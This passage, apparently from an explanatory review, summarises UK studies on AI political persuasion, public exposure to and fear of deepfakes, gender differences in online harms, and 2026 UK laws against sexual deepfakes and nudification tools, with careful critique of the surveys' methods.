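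Kobi Hackenburg, another of Sippy's co-authors on the 2024 study, has since studied whether AI can change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom talked to a model that urged them to sign a real petition. Those urged to sign were more likely to do so than people who discussed a neutral topic with an AI, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

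The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that the chatbots mainly mobilised sympathisers. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that they had paid people to take part and that signing a petition takes little effort. An operation would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot. Neither this study nor the one by Chen and colleagues measured votes.

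An analysis of a Russian-backed propaganda site, summarised in PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, provides real-world evidence closer to what DisElect simulated. It found that AI tools significantly increased the site's output without making its messages less credible or persuasive. This fits the 2024 finding about cheap, plausible text, although the persuasiveness of each article is a poor measure of how many people the site influenced.

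*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also offers some support for the call for AI literacy. It tested short warnings that LLMs can sound confident while being inaccurate or one-sided, and that someone may have instructed them to persuade. One version also identified the side the model had been instructed to argue. A real operation would conceal this, so the general warning is the more realistic test.

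## Surveys of the British public on deepfakes and online harms

Sippy was the first author of *Behind the Deepfake*, a survey published in July 2024. It asked people about their own encounters with deepfakes, whereas the DisElect experiments had tested readers on material that researchers chose. Sippy and colleagues questioned 1,403 UK adults between 31 May and 5 June 2024, about a month before the general election. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity.

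Most earlier academic work had tested whether deepfakes deceive people or whether people can spot them. One of the few surveys of people's experiences with deepfakes was from 2019, before the technology improved, and covered only image-based abuse.

### Exposure to deepfakes

Respondents said whether they had personally encountered each of six types of deepfake.

| Type of deepfake | Had encountered it |
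|---|---|
| Celebrities, such as actors, musicians and influencers | 50.2% |
| Videos made for entertainment or education | 49.3% |
| Politicians | 34.1% |
| Pornographic images or videos made without consent | 18.8% |
| Other potentially harmful deepfakes, such as health misinformation | 15.8% |
| Impersonation of someone the respondent knows, for fraud | 9.0% |

The headline figure of 15% for harmful deepfakes is the average of the last three rows (14.5% before rounding). The share of people who had seen at least one harmful deepfake is higher. It must be at least 18.8%, which is the share who had seen pornographic deepfakes.

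Men reported more exposure than women to every type except fraud, and younger people generally reported more than older people. The 25–34 age group reported the most exposure to fraud (13.6%) and to the "other" harmful category (23.9%), while the youngest adults reported the most exposure to the remaining four types.

These figures depend on people recognising and remembering deepfakes. Someone who mistook a fake video for a real one would not report it, so the most convincing deepfakes are the least likely to be counted. The figures can also be too high, because people can misremember or mistake a genuine clip for a fake.

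### The placebo method

To estimate how often people falsely remembered political deepfakes, Sippy and colleagues listed six that had circulated, including audio of Keir Starmer swearing at staff and an image of Rishi Sunak pouring a bad pint. They also listed five placebos they had made up, such as a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine. Allcott and Gentzkow had used a similar method to study fake news in the 2016 US election.

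If people falsely recall real and invented items equally often, subtracting one average from the other removes the false memories:

*estimated true recall = average recall of real deepfakes − average recall of invented ones*

With the published figures, this is 9.1% − 3.5% = 5.6%. The paper gives 5.7%, probably because of rounding (for example, 9.14 − 3.46 = 5.68). The 5.7% therefore already excludes false recall. By this estimate, more than a third of the apparent recall was false.

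On average, 5.7% of respondents had seen each of these six political deepfakes, though Sippy and colleagues described this figure as the share who had been exposed to them. The share who had seen at least one could be anywhere from 5.7%, if the same people had seen all six, to about 34% (6 × 5.7%), if nobody had seen more than one.

The method has other weaknesses. An invented story about Liz Truss having an affair with Boris Johnson may be easier or harder to "remember" than a real deepfake of Sadiq Khan. People may also have read news reports about a real deepfake without seeing it, and the subtraction cannot correct for this because the invented ones had no news coverage. Nor does it account for deepfakes that people forgot or never noticed.

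The six broad types in the table had no placebo items. False recall of 3.5% would make little difference to the figure for celebrities but would account for more than a third of the 9% for fraud.

### Comparison with Ofcom's figures

Ofcom, the communications regulator, ran its own poll in the same month. *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024) found that 43% of people aged 16 and over thought they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months. Among adults who had, 14% had seen a sexual one. That is about 6% of all adults, about a third of the 18.8% in the Turing survey.

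The Turing question was not restricted to a particular period, which probably accounts for much of the gap. How each survey led up to the question could also matter, since Sippy and colleagues asked all respondents directly about sexual deepfakes. The technology news site DIGIT summarised a report that mentions both surveys and explains that prevalence is hard to measure because deepfakes are meant to deceive and definitions vary.

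Ofcom also asked who the sexual deepfakes depicted. Of the people who had seen one, 64% said it showed a celebrity or public figure, 15% someone they knew, and 6% themselves. Only 151 adults answered, so the 6% is about nine people.

In another Ofcom survey, from the week before the July 2024 election, four in ten adults said they had encountered misinformation or deepfakes in the previous four weeks, according to The Independent's *Four in 10 UK adults encountered misinformation in a single month*. This is consistent with the low recall of particular political deepfakes, because the question also covered every other kind of false content.

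### Concern, confidence and trust

Far more people worried about deepfakes than had seen a harmful one. In the Turing survey, 90.4% were somewhat or very concerned about the spread of deepfakes. The figure was 94.3% for child sexual abuse material, 92.1% for distrust in information and 87.4% for effects on elections. Respondents were given the name of each danger before answering, and expressing concern takes no effort, so the near-unanimous answers are weak evidence of people's priorities.

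Respondents' personal fears varied more from one danger to another. Fraud was the most common fear, with 60.7% somewhat or very fearful that someone would impersonate them to trick their friends or family. Half feared a deepfake that, for example, showed them saying something offensive, and 26.1% feared becoming a target of deepfake pornography.

Women were more fearful in every case. Pornographic deepfakes were feared by 33.2% of women and 18.2% of men, which makes women about 82% more likely to fear them. The paper reports that women were 127.4% more likely, but that figure compares odds, meaning the number of people who are fearful divided by the number who are not.

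About 8% of respondents had made a deepfake. The question covered any purpose, including swapping a friend's face into a film clip for fun, so the figure does not measure abuse.

Only 17.4% thought they could spot a deepfake, 16.5% thought they could not, and the rest were unsure. Ofcom found even less confidence, at 9%. These doubts seem justified. Kingston University's *Next-level scams* (2026) describes a test by the consumer organisation Which? where many people struggled to tell deepfake videos from real ones. Readers in the DisElect study had similar trouble with AI-written text.

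About 70% of respondents still trusted online audio and video, at least somewhat, to be genuine. Sippy and colleagues took this as a sign that people may need to be more sceptical. That does not necessarily follow, because the question was about online content in general, and trusting it "somewhat" is reasonable if most of it is genuine. Teaching people to doubt everything could also increase the distrust that 92.1% of respondents were worried about.

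### Remedies

Respondents could choose as many remedies as they liked from two lists, one for social media platforms and one for everyone else.

| Remedy | Support |
|---|---|
| Platforms ban or suspend users who distribute harmful deepfakes | 87.3% |
| Platforms make it easier to report deepfakes and request removal | 82.4% |
| Platforms add warning labels or watermarks | 76.6% |
| Strict laws against creating and distributing harmful deepfakes | 72.1% |
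| Bans on platforms that host harmful deepfakes | 71.8% |
| More education in schools | 69.3% |
| More police training on deepfakes made without consent | 69.1% |
| Bans on apps that can create harmful deepfakes | 60.8% |
| Media literacy courses and public awareness campaigns | 51.1% |

Sippy and colleagues particularly emphasised easier reporting and removal, because some victims do not want to pursue a criminal case. They also called for better enforcement of the law. For the public, they recommended media literacy programmes and "pre-bunking", which prepares people for misleading content before they encounter it. Respondents supported education in schools more than courses and campaigns for the wider public. The support for police training matches a recommendation in Sippy's earlier study of digital harms in India.

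The survey is good evidence that people wanted platforms and the government to act, but weaker evidence of which action they would choose, because the questions did not mention drawbacks. For instance, banning apps that can make harmful deepfakes could also remove tools people use for harmless jokes.

### Men, women and online harms

The other survey took place a year earlier, in June 2023, and covered 1,992 UK adults, again from Prolific. Sippy co-wrote the paper, which first appeared in March 2024 as *Understanding gender differences in experiences and concerns surrounding online harms*. The latest version is titled *Women are less comfortable expressing opinions online than men*, which is the main finding. An index record for a version published in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026 lists Enock, Stevens and Sippy as authors.

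Participants answered questions about 15 harms, including trolling, cyberstalking, doxing (publishing someone's private details) and cyberflashing (sending unwanted sexual images). Men and women had seen similar amounts of harmful content overall, but they differed in the types they had seen and in the harms aimed at them personally.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Saw misogyny in the past year | 53% | 48% |
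| Saw threats of physical violence in the past year | 27% | 35% |
| Were a target of misogyny | 13% | 5% |
| Were a target of cyberflashing | 5% | 2% |
| Were a target of trolling | 11% | 22% |
| Feared being a target of trolling | 47% | 29% |
| Feared receiving threats of sexual violence | 53% | 26% |
| Comfortable expressing political opinions online | 23% | 40% |
| Comfortable challenging content they disagree with | 22% | 40% |
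| Comfortable sharing photos of themselves | 23% | 23% |

Enock and colleagues emphasise that women are more often the targets of "contact-based" harms, including image-based abuse, cyberstalking and cyberflashing. The evidence for image-based abuse is weaker than for the other two, because very few people had experienced it (1.6% of women and 0.7% of men) and the difference did not reach the study's threshold for statistical significance. Men were more often the targets of hate speech, misinformation, trolling and threats of physical violence.

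Women were nevertheless more afraid than men of all 15 harms. Trolling is the clearest example: men were twice as likely to have been a target but much less likely to fear it. Women may find the same message more threatening, or may avoid harm by taking more precautions. They used all seven safety tools in the survey more than men, and 89% had made an account private, compared with 81% of men. Women may also be more willing to admit fear, and the survey cannot rule this out.

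Both women (65%) and men (60%) named the media as a source of their fear more often than any other. Horizon's *The impact of online misogyny and sexism on participation and wellbeing* (2026), which cites this survey, notes that the media report such surveys in terms of victimisation. Coverage of the problem could therefore add to the fear that later surveys measure.

Women were also less comfortable sharing personal information online (7.5% against 11% of men), but men and women were about equally comfortable sharing photos of themselves, their friends or their activities. To test whether fear was linked to reluctance to take part online, the researchers ran 84 regressions, one for each combination of 12 fears and seven online activities. Each controlled for gender, age and internet use. On average, people who feared a harm were 25% less comfortable sharing opinions, photos or other information.

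These associations do not prove that fear silences women. A dislike of confrontation could make someone both fear trolling and avoid political arguments. The survey also did not ask how comfortable people were expressing political views face to face, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with the internet. With 84 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about four would look significant by chance alone.

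The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Participants had to spend at least 45 seconds reading definitions of the harms, then answered questions about exposure and fear before saying how comfortable they were online. People who have just read about cyberstalking may feel less comfortable than usual. More direct evidence is that 59% of women and 41% of men said fear made them less likely to share opinions, though people can be wrong about their own motives.

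Both Turing samples also came from an online panel, which leaves out people who rarely use the internet. Matching a sample by age, gender and ethnicity does not make it representative in other ways. In the deepfake survey, 55.7% of respondents had a degree-level qualification, probably a higher share than in the general population.

Other UK figures support the pattern of exposure. In Ofcom's *Experiences of hateful content*, 76% of men and 78% of women had encountered online hate, but women were more likely to have seen sexist content (61% against 53%). Horizon also cites a survey of Generation Z in which 20% of women had left or avoided certain platforms after seeing misogyny. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) describes UK adults in general, not only women, as more passive and more cautious on social media.

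### UK law on AI-made intimate images in 2026

When Sippy and colleagues wrote their paper, the government's Criminal Justice Bill included a proposed offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The paper cited experts who objected that prosecutors would have to prove the creator's intent. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

The offence that later became law in England and Wales deals with this objection. It covers anyone who intentionally creates an intimate image of another adult, or asks for one, without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. Prosecutors do not have to prove a motive. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. Only magistrates' courts can try it, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland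 Assembly. Scotland has consulted on a similar law.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April. Since 29 June, section 99 of the Act has made it a crime to make, adapt or supply a "nudification" tool, which generates fake intimate images of people. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the ban covers apps, websites, AI models and bots.

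A court must decide whether a reasonable person would think someone had made or supplied the tool for this use. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people using it without the subject's consent. This matters most for general-purpose image generators, which can make nude images but have many other uses. The offence also applies to UK nationals and UK companies acting abroad.

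The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists several other measures that resemble what respondents wanted in 2024. Platforms must have systems that remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report, although the factsheet gives no start date. Courts can order convicted offenders to delete images. The act also bans AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material, the danger that worried most respondents.

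DSIT, the government's technology department, promised to bring chatbots such as Grok under the Online Safety Act and to make creating or sharing non-consensual intimate images a "priority offence" under it. The 2026 act gives the Technology Secretary the power to regulate chatbots that the Online Safety Act does not already cover, but new duties will apply only once ministers use that power.

These laws mostly deal with sexual images, whereas respondents were more likely to fear fraud. Sippy and colleagues noted that existing laws cover some political deepfakes, but cited a campaign group's view that regulators needed clearer guidance on enforcement.

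Laws against sexual deepfakes are also difficult to enforce. International Business Times UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that anonymity, platform data and international borders can hinder prosecutions, citing investigations into images made with Grok. In a similar case described in Sippy's Indian study, Delhi police could not get information from GitHub. On 15 October 2026, more than three months after the nudification offence took effect, the Home Office gave police guidance on it in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).
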